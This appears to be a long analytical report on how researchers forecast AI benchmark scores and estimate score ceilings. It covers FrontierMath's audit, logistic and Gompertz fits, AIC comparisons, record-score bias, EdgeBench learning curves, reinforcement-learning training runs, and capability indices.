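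量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the audit came about after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each one. Strong models made the search easier, but they weren't available when forecasters needed an error rate for the early scores.

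Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 Tier 4 problems that were corrected and seven that were removed, leaving 43 of the original 50. If all 19 had been unanswerable, the highest attainable score on the original set was 62 percent. It may have been higher, because a model can sometimes get the expected answer to a flawed problem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two earlier repairs of such errors. The marking program for one problem was faulty, so Epoch AI had to give credit to five versions of OpenAI's models that had answered correctly. In the other case, the problem statement was wrong. The test has 48 private problems, so each repair could change a model's score by about two percentage points.

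The audit also casts doubt on the 70 percent limit that Epoch AI had estimated for October 2025 models, because it left only 57 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged. Many problems that had seemed too hard for the models may have been faulty.

Model rankings stayed similar after the revision, but all scores rose. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38 percent on the old Tier 4. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the new version, though much of the increase came from a better model. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

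Leaks are a smaller worry on FrontierMath because most of its problems are private. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

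GPT-6 Astra's score is itself reassuring. OpenAI had no access to 20 of the old private problems, and the revision removed at most seven of these, so at least 13 remained. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in the whole test, so it must have solved all or all but one of them. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

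## MMLU, GPQA, Cybench and OSWorld: fitted ceilings against a fixed 100 percent

A forecaster who doesn't know a benchmark's ceiling can estimate it from the scores or fix it at 100 percent. Krakauer estimated it for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and for GPQA Diamond, and got 94 and 92 percent. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues fixed it at 100 percent for Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. They predicted a score of 66 percent for January 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was already 82 percent. Their choice of ceiling can't explain why the forecast was too low, because no ceiling can be higher than 100 percent.

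### The Gompertz curve

Krakauer fitted three shapes to the running record on each benchmark: a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve. The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but its two halves don't mirror each other:

score(t) = L × exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

A Gompertz curve starts to slow at 37 percent of its ceiling, compared with 50 percent for a logistic curve, and then approaches the ceiling more gradually. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz derived the formula in 1825 from the observation that death rates rise exponentially with age.

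The choice between the two S-curves can change the fitted ceiling considerably. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 40, 60 and 75 percent in three successive years. One logistic curve with a floor of 0 and one Gompertz curve pass through all three scores, but the logistic curve levels off at 90 percent and the Gompertz curve at 99. The Gompertz curve reaches a threshold of 90 percent 1.8 years after the last score, while the logistic curve approaches that threshold without ever reaching it.

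Another year of data would barely help to choose between the logistic and Gompertz curves. They predict 83 and 85 percent for the fourth year, a difference of about one standard error on a 500-question test.

### Choosing a curve by AIC

To choose among his three shapes, Krakauer used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here p is the number of parameters, and the likelihood measures how well the curve fits. A lower AIC is better, and the term 2p penalises extra parameters. Krakauer's S-curves have four parameters each (the fourth is normally a floor) and a line has two, so an S-curve has to fit noticeably better than a line to get a lower AIC.

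The size of the gap in AIC matters more than the order of the curves. A curve whose AIC is Δ higher than the best one's has exp(−Δ/2) times as much support, which is about 90 percent for a gap of 0.2 and less than 1 percent for a gap of 10. The table shows the gap between each of Krakauer's curves and the best one.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Ceiling of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
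| MMLU | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 | none |

On MMLU, all three shapes fit about equally well, including the line, which has no ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, the line fits clearly worse, so the scores had begun to bend, but the two S-curves fit almost equally well. Krakauer gives a ceiling only for the best-fitting curve. In the example above, the Gompertz ceiling was nine points higher than the logistic one, so the 92 percent ceiling for GPQA Diamond may depend as much on a 0.1 difference in AIC as on the scores.

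With so few points, even these comparisons are biased toward the S-curves. Statisticians often add a correction for small samples, 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of points. For MMLU it adds 20 to each S-curve and only 3 to the line, so the line would win by about 16. The line would win on HumanEval too. Seven points are too few to support four parameters, but the line's win doesn't mean progress on these tests is linear, since a rising line must eventually pass 100 percent.

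The MATH row looks odd because the logistic curve lost to the line by 7.5, when it should lose by no more than about 4, the penalty for its two extra parameters. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling can be stretched until its middle section is almost straight, so it should never fit much worse than a line. The fitting program probably stopped before it found the best curve, or Krakauer had limited the range of the parameters.

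AIC also does not depend on whether a fitted ceiling is possible, which is why a curve with a ceiling of 104 percent could have the best AIC on HumanEval. Krakauer interprets this result as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated. Capping the ceiling at 100 percent would rule out such values, but the capped estimate would often be exactly 100.

### What a running record does to the fit

Krakauer had MMLU scores for 30 models but only seven points on the running record of best scores. Using only record scores introduces errors that neither least squares nor AIC accounts for.

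Record scores are biased upward. Suppose 20 models are released one after another, all with a true ability of 80 percent, and each takes a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. On average, the record will be about 83.3 percent after five models, 84.4 after ten and 85.3 after 20. It rises quickly and then slowly, much like a curve nearing its ceiling, even though the models' true ability hasn't changed.

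A lucky record also hides later progress. If the record is 85 percent and a new model's true ability is 83 percent, the new model will beat the record only about one time in four, so the plot stays flat while the models improve. Companies can also cause flat stretches when they stop publishing scores on an older benchmark, as Krakauer says they have for several of the 14 benchmarks in his data.

The errors are also correlated, because a lucky score raises the score that the next record must beat. Least squares treats each point as independent, so seven or ten records carry less information than the formulas assume.

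A fitted ceiling is very sensitive to this kind of luck. The next table shows predictions of the fourth score when the first three are 40, 60 and 75 percent, with three lucky points added to the second or third. One prediction comes from a logistic curve with a fitted ceiling, and the other from a logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100 percent.

| Scores | Fitted ceiling | Fourth score, free ceiling | Fourth score, ceiling of 100% |
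|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 75 | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| 40, 63, 75 | 81% | 79% | 87% |
| 40, 60, 78 | 105% | 91% | 89% |

Lucky scores in the middle of the series make the curve seem to flatten, and lucky scores at the end remove most of the bend. Three points are enough to move the fitted ceiling from 81 to 105 percent and the forecast by 12 points. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, the forecast moves by only about two points. But if the true ceiling is 90 percent, the fixed curve's forecast is three to six points too high regardless of luck. Fixing the ceiling therefore replaces a large random error with a smaller systematic one, at least for a forecast one year ahead. The systematic error in the date for reaching a threshold of 90 percent or more could be unlimited, because the fixed curve gives a date even though scores would never reach that threshold.

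### Forecasts with the ceiling fixed

Pimpale and colleagues built on a 2024 study by David Owen, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, to the computing power used in training. Pimpale and colleagues say he could predict the average over many tasks but not the score on a single task.

They compared six ways of forecasting the frontier score. Three start from a model's release date and three from its training compute. Like Owen, they adjusted the compute for models trained on more data than is efficient for their size. Two of the methods use a logistic curve to predict the score directly, one from the release date and the other from the logarithm of compute. They fixed the curve's ceiling at 100 percent in every forecast except the one for RE-Bench, where they used 1.67, the average of the published task ceilings.

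The other four methods first fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One measure of ability is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible.

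The two steps together give a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, so the second step doesn't change the shape of the forecast. But it lets forecasters fit the S-curve to every model rather than only to the few that set records, which helps them estimate the growth rate.

### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

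| Route to the score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting scores from release date through PC-1 worked best. The actual forecasts used Elo instead, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating but many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

Errors of eight to ten points are large for such short forecasts. Some test windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. The backtest also can't show whether 100 percent was a good ceiling, because all six methods used it. They would have had to run the same test with a fitted ceiling or a lower fixed one to find out.

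### Predictions for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, models that can run commands and edit files. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one. They therefore made a low forecast from their own tests of 17 models and a high one that included the best published results.

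For SWE-bench Verified, the low forecast for January 2026 was 54 percent and the high forecast was 87 percent. The low forecast had scores reaching 90 percent in January 2028, and the high forecast in March 2026. No plausible error in the ceiling would have moved the January 2026 forecast by 33 points, the gap between the two. Even with simple tools, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76 percent in Vals AI's test, far above the low forecast.

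The next table compares the high forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. RE-Bench had only one forecast, based on METR's tests of eight models. The last column is a rough check on the role of the ceiling. It takes the growth rate that would have led from the end-of-2024 record to the forecast, then gives the ceiling at which that rate would have produced the actual score.

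| Benchmark | Record, end of 2024 | Forecast, January 2026 | Result, end of 2025 | Ceiling that would explain the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | 169% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | none is high enough |

Only the miss on SWE-bench Verified could have come from the ceiling. A ceiling of 88 percent is close to the range that Epoch AI's error estimate implies and a little above the 83.6 percent from OpenAI's audit. But slower growth towards 100 percent would also explain the miss, and a single result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The forecast date was more accurate than the forecast score, since models had passed 90 percent by May 2026, about two months later than forecast. Leaked answers may have helped them.

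The Cybench forecast clearly got the growth rate wrong. It predicted a score of 66 percent, which required the odds of solving a task to rise 3.6-fold in a year, but they rose 8.5-fold. A lower ceiling would have made the forecast worse. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so chance can shift a score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the forecast's 16-point error.

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey made nearly the same mistake, with a median forecast of 62 percent. Epoch AI suggests that many of them didn't extrapolate the trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Neither reason can apply to the fitted curve, whose forecast was only four points higher. A more likely common cause is that reasoning models sped up progress in 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method left out gains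 from letting models reason for longer.

The growth rate was also the main problem on RE-Bench. Even with no ceiling, the implied growth would have taken the record only to 0.82. Part of the gap arose because METR had made little effort to get the best scores from its eight models, while the later results came from the best of many attempts. The central date for a score of 1 was December 2026, about a year too late, but the forecast had a wide 95 percent interval, from August 2025 to May 2033.

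### OSWorld and a threshold far below the ceiling

OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an AI system can use a computer. Its tasks include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet. For the human baseline, computer science students attempted all 369 tasks with software that was new to them. They solved 72.4 percent, while the best model at the time solved 12.2 percent.

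The ceiling is uncertain here too. A later review by Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks, which suggests a ceiling near 90 percent. It could be higher, because some of the errors make a task too easy to pass. Using 90 instead of 100 percent hardly changes the forecast for reaching the human baseline. The table starts from the record of 24.5 percent at the beginning of 2025 and assumes a growth rate of 2 per year.

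| Ceiling | Months to the human baseline of 72.4% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 20 |
| 95% | 13 | 24 |
| 90% | 14 | never |
| 80% | 18 | never |

A forecaster who ignored the faulty tasks would have been about two months early for the human baseline.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, dates the crossing to 11 December 2025, when a system from the company Simular scored 72.6 percent. The system used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and chose among ten attempts at each task. It beat the students by 0.2 points, about a tenth of the standard error. Simular's system averaged 66 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 75.0 percent for a single model in March 2026. The date AI reached human level is therefore about three months later if such combined systems don't count, a larger difference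 than the choice between a ceiling of 90 and one of 100 percent makes.

The baseline may be out of date, because the students worked on the original version of the tasks. According to the *OSWorld* website, the developers repaired tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI found that this changed most of the instructions. If a tenth of the original tasks were impossible, the students solved about 80 percent of the rest, a score AI systems first reached in April 2026. The repairs also make the growth rate hard to measure, because fixing a faulty task can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved.

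OSWorld's record also shows that a ceiling fitted to the data can be too low. At three evenly spaced dates, the record was 60.8 percent (early August 2025), 69.9 percent (mid-November) and 74.5 percent (late February 2026). The logistic curve through these scores levels off at 78 percent. A system passed that level in April, and by late July the record was 90.2 percent, at least 12 points above the curve. A curve with a ceiling fixed at 100 percent, drawn through the August and February scores, gives 82 percent for late July, which is eight points too low.

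The slowdown that distorted the free fit lasted from October to February, when the record rose by less than five points. The October record was hard for single-attempt systems to beat because it came from a system that chose among ten attempts. Single-attempt scores rose over those months without raising the record, so the record flattened more than the underlying progress did.

### Ceilings fitted to compute

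A ceiling fitted to thousands of scores can be more dependable than one fitted to ten. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, mostly for models that anyone can download. They wanted to estimate the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, the computation used in the first and longest stage of training.

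The fitted boundary is the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute fall below, rather than the best score, which can be a fluke. It is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Its floor and ceiling are estimated from the data, and the ceiling can't exceed 100 percent. For 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 42 percent on GPQA, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH.

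Zhang and colleagues checked whether the boundaries last by dividing the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and testing it on the next. If a boundary still holds, about 98 percent of the newer models should fall below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. On MATH, more than the expected 2 percent of newer models scored above the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of instruction-following.

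The two-point margin is lenient towards boundaries that are too high. The share of models below a boundary can't exceed 100 percent, so even a boundary that is much too high misses the 98 percent target by only two points. The researchers' other error measure penalises high boundaries, and it was also stable on those four benchmarks. But they tested each curve only on amounts of compute that both periods covered. The results therefore support the boundary within the range of the data but don't test the ceiling beyond it.

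Progress over time can also be fast when the boundary in compute is stable, because developers keep using more compute. The 42 percent on GPQA is the score they can expect from a fixed budget, and the leading models have far larger budgets.

In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score a model could reach at a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the numbers set in training. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, that score rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hard MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. They attribute the rise in attainable math scores to better algorithms, which a curve fitted to compute alone can't predict.

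## Learning curves within one run: ceilings estimated from dense data

A ceiling is easier to estimate when every score comes from a single controlled run and is plotted against compute or working time instead of the date. In 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities fitted a curve to the first half of a training run to estimate its ceiling, and the second half followed the curve closely. Forecasts of AI agents' scores over a 12-hour working session have also been accurate, although some were accurate without an accurate ceiling.

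### The log-sigmoid curve

Studies of single runs often use the log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the working time so far, S(t) is the score at that time, S_max is the ceiling, and t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The exponent β sets how steep the climb is. The formula is the ordinary logistic curve with the logarithm of working time in place of the date, so progress along the curve depends on the factor by which working time grows rather than the number of hours added. Reaching 90 percent of the ceiling takes 81 times as long as reaching 10 percent if β is 1, and nine times as long if β is 2.

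The curve also approaches its ceiling slowly. When β is 1, each doubling of the working time well past the midpoint only halves the remaining gap.

### Twelve hours on 134 tasks

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) is a benchmark that records such curves on 134 long tasks, including designing a processor, planning vehicle routes and writing machine-checked proofs. An AI agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submits attempts to a hidden judge and gets feedback. The curve shows the agent's best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 100.

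The accompanying paper, also called *EdgeBench* (2026), tested five models with three 12-hour runs per task, giving 402 learning curves per model. Individual curves are jagged, with plateaus and jumps. In one run on a gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved on its previous best by at least 0.1 points. Averaging over tasks smooths the curves, and the error of the fitted log-sigmoid falls steadily as the average includes more tasks.

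The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average and predicted the rest. The typical error was below one point for all five models.

That is a good result, but the scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, and a best-so-far score can never fall.

### Does an accurate forecast confirm the ceiling?

The published averages allow a rough check. Exactly one log-sigmoid passes through a model's average scores at hours 2, 4 and 8. The table shows that curve's forecast for hour 12 and its ceiling, then how the ceiling changes if the hour-8 score is half a point lower or higher.

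| Model | Actual score, hour 12 | Forecast for hour 12 | Ceiling | Ceiling with hour-8 score half a point lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54 | 52 or 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 52 or 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 40.1 | 55 | 46 or 86 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 66 | 48 or 208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 31.1 | 35 | 32 or 40 |

Even these three-point curves forecast the hour-12 scores to within one point. Their ceilings are much less certain. GLM-5.1 has the second-lowest score at hour 12 but the highest estimated ceiling. Changing its hour-8 score by half a point can move that ceiling from 48 to 208, although the maximum possible score is 100. The same change moves its hour-12 forecast by about one point in either direction. So a 12-hour forecast mostly tests the next few hours of the curve rather than its ceiling.

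The estimate of Opus 4.8's ceiling is steadier because its curve had already started to level off. By hour 8, the model had reached about 92 percent of its estimated ceiling, while GLM-5.1 had reached just over half of its own. The researchers' fits used many more scores than this check, so their ranges would be narrower.

The paper also reports runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the log-sigmoid fitted those closely too. Because these fits used all the data from each run, they support the curve's shape over longer periods but don't test whether a ceiling estimated from earlier data would have held.

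### Other curves that fit nearly as well

Across the 12-, 28- and 72-hour runs, three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390. A straight line in the logarithm of time fitted clearly worse, with an error of 0.717, so the bend in the data was real.

The choice of S-curve can still greatly change the estimated ceiling. A Gompertz curve in the logarithm of time, drawn through GLM-5.1's scores at hours 2, 4 and 8, levels off at 99 instead of 66, although both curves give 37.5 for hour 12. For Opus 4.8, the two ceilings differ by only about one point.

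Since the fits couldn't settle the matter, the *EdgeBench* researchers chose the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons. They picture a task as many small units of score, where earning one unit makes related units easier to earn. If x is the share of attainable units earned so far, progress follows

dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at the start because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because few units remain. The logarithm comes from the further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much the agent has to search.

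This theory assumes that the set of attainable units is fixed. The paper notes that longer work could make new units attainable, which would raise the ceiling, and that S_max is "not necessarily" an absolute limit. It also warns that an average over tasks need not follow a single log-sigmoid. If quick tasks produce most of the early gains and slow tasks most of the later ones, the early part of the average curve may predict its ceiling poorly, even if it looks smooth.

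### Estimating a training run's ceiling from its first half

Reinforcement learning is training by rewarding good outputs. A model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of output more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how a model's pass rate on mathematics problems rises with training compute. They used a log-sigmoid with a starting level:

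pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). R0 is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their longest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. The researchers fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and estimated a ceiling of 64.5 percent. Later scores stayed close to the curve and flattened near 65 percent.

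The next table shows how far this run and two others had progressed when the fit ended. The last two columns are calculated from the published parameters. Scout is a larger model from Meta.

| Run | GPU-hours used for the fit | GPU-hours in total | Ceiling | Share of gain made by end of fit | Share made by end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard batches | 8,000 | 16,000 | 61.0% | 90% | 97% |
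| 8-billion-parameter model, large batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 64.5% | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 71.0% | 90% | 98% |

All three fits used data up to three to five times the midpoint compute, when the model had made about nine tenths of its eventual gain. In the longest run, the remaining gain was at most about three percentage points. The forecasts succeeded, and by the end the scores were close enough to the ceiling to check it directly, but this doesn't show that anyone could have estimated the ceiling from the first tenth of a run.

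The estimate was also stable. Leaving out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours still gave 64.5 percent, and fitting the entire run gave 65.5 percent. In three separate runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points. The search allowed only ceilings between 45 and 80 percent, but these estimates lie well inside that range, so the limits probably had little effect.

Even with this much data, the estimated ceiling depended on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, A − D/C^B, which is almost identical to the log-sigmoid at high compute. It gave a ceiling of 100 percent when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74 percent when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. It gave the right ceiling only when they fitted just the late, flat part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

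A fitted ceiling is also valid only if training stays stable. One popular training recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit. A curve fitted to its earlier scores would not have predicted this.

### Runs that stop before the bend

Many training runs are too short to show a plateau. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to solve chess puzzles and chose not to estimate a ceiling, because most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve. They instead used a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling because every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

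Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well log-linear and log-sigmoid curves fitted early in training predict later results. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, one on mathematics problems and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

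The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that they separated, and neither was always more accurate. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The scores of the model trained on both subjects levelled off, and the log-sigmoid curve better predicted its average score and its scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one planning benchmark. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

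Cheng and colleagues also fitted the curves against both GPU-hours and training steps. The two measures don't rise in proportion, because the model's answers got longer during training and each step took more computing time. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained on both subjects scored 36.7 percent at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5 percent by GPU-hours and 38.0 percent by steps, so the choice of measure would determine whether the fitted curve ever reached a threshold of 40 percent.

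The log-sigmoid fits also gave the mathematics-only model a ceiling of 100 percent on the MATH500 benchmark, but only because the fitting program capped the ceiling at that value. The researchers warn that their fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

A similar problem arises in pretraining, where the unknown limit is a floor that the model's error falls towards. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the fitted rate of improvement depended on the floor the researchers assumed.

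### One run and the whole field

The longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study had about 75 evaluations, while Krakauer's record for MMLU had seven data points. Each evaluation used 16 attempts at each of 1,000 fixed problems, so chance in the model's answers adds an error of at most 0.4 points. For a single attempt at a 500-question test, that error can be more than two points. The run also continued well past the midpoint of its learning curve, whereas early benchmark scores by definition come before the midpoint.

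In a training run, the model, the training problems and the recipe stay the same from start to finish, so the ceiling A is a property of that combination. A benchmark record combines results from many recipes, and companies choose each new one because they expect it to do better. More careful testing would make the record less noisy, and waiting would eventually supply scores from past the midpoint, but neither would keep the method fixed.

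Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that a new recipe can easily move the ceiling. In one of their earlier recipes, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent. In their final recipe, letting the model write longer answers raised it from 61.0 to 64.5 percent, although progress was slower at first. In either case, a forecaster who correctly estimated the ceiling from the original run would have been wrong about the ceiling after the change.

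On EdgeBench, changing only the settings shifts the whole curve. Increasing the amount of text Opus 4.8 could work with from 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments) raised its score at hour 12 by 4.4 points on a subset of 42 tasks. New models make a larger difference. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

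Researchers can also repeat a run to see how much its ceiling varies, or extend it to check a forecast, as Khatri and colleagues did. Forecasters of AI progress have only one historical series of frontier scores, and they can extend it only by waiting. They could have learned a good deal from a complete learning curve for GPT-5-Codex about how that model would do with more time, but not when a model like GPT-5.5 would arrive or how much faster it would learn.

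## Scales without a ceiling: capability indices and longer tasks

Forecasters can avoid the unknown ceiling by forecasting a quantity with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. But researchers still have to estimate both from a finite set of tasks, and few of those tasks remain hard for the strongest models.

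### How the index links benchmarks

The method behind the index comes from Ho and colleagues. Their formula predicts a score from a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The method can compare an older and a newer model that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as a third model was scored on both of their benchmarks. The third model's score on the older benchmark shows how capable it is. Given that capability, its score on the newer benchmark shows how difficult that benchmark is, which puts the newer model on the same scale. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together, by least squares, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

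The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so these parameters are structurally non-identifiable. Ho and colleagues solved this by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

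A single number can't describe a model fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

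### A trend of 0.55 units a year

The fit uses no dates, yet the capability of frontier models rose in a nearly straight line over time. The rise was about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make such numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizons:

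time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

Later results allow a rough check of the trend and the formula together. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and adding 0.55 units a year gives a capability of about 3.25 in September 2026. The formula converts this to a horizon of 27 hours, or 18 to 44 hours using the interval for the trend. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, while METR's original exponential gave only six. The index-based forecast did well, especially since the formula was derived from models with horizons of a few hours at most.

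But even on a scale without a ceiling, a forecast can be wrong when something changes the pace of progress, as reasoning models did in late 2024. In a crude backtest with the published capabilities, a line through GPT-4 (1.60 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81 in June 2024) gives 2.0 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. The error of 0.65 units equals about 14 months of progress at the average rate.

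The line rests on only two points, and it is flatter because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time. But extending the full trend of 0.55 units a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gives only 2.43 for August 2025. Ho and colleagues estimated that trend from data that already included reasoning models, so a forecaster in 2024 would probably have done worse.

A capability index can reveal a change of pace that a saturated benchmark would hide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The public part of the evidence relies largely on a capability index, AECI. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated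 speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz accepts that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

### A wrong ceiling inside the index

The formula assumes that every benchmark has a ceiling of 100 percent, but Ho and colleagues mention that errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below that. A small invented example shows how much this could matter.

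Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have 500 questions and a slope of 1, and Easy has a difficulty of 0. A medium model scores 80 percent on Easy and 20 percent on Hard. A strong model scores 92.4 percent on Easy and 50 percent on Hard. If Easy has a ceiling L, a model's capability according to Easy alone is

C = ln(score / (L − score))

The table shows three estimates of the strong model's capability. The last column converts the difference to time, at 0.55 units a year.

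| How the strong model's capability is estimated | Easy's ceiling 100% | Easy's ceiling 95% | Difference in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Easy alone | 2.50 | 3.57 | 23 months |
| From Hard, using the medium model as the link | 2.77 | 3.06 | 6 months |
| From all four scores together | 2.70 | 3.13 | 9 months |

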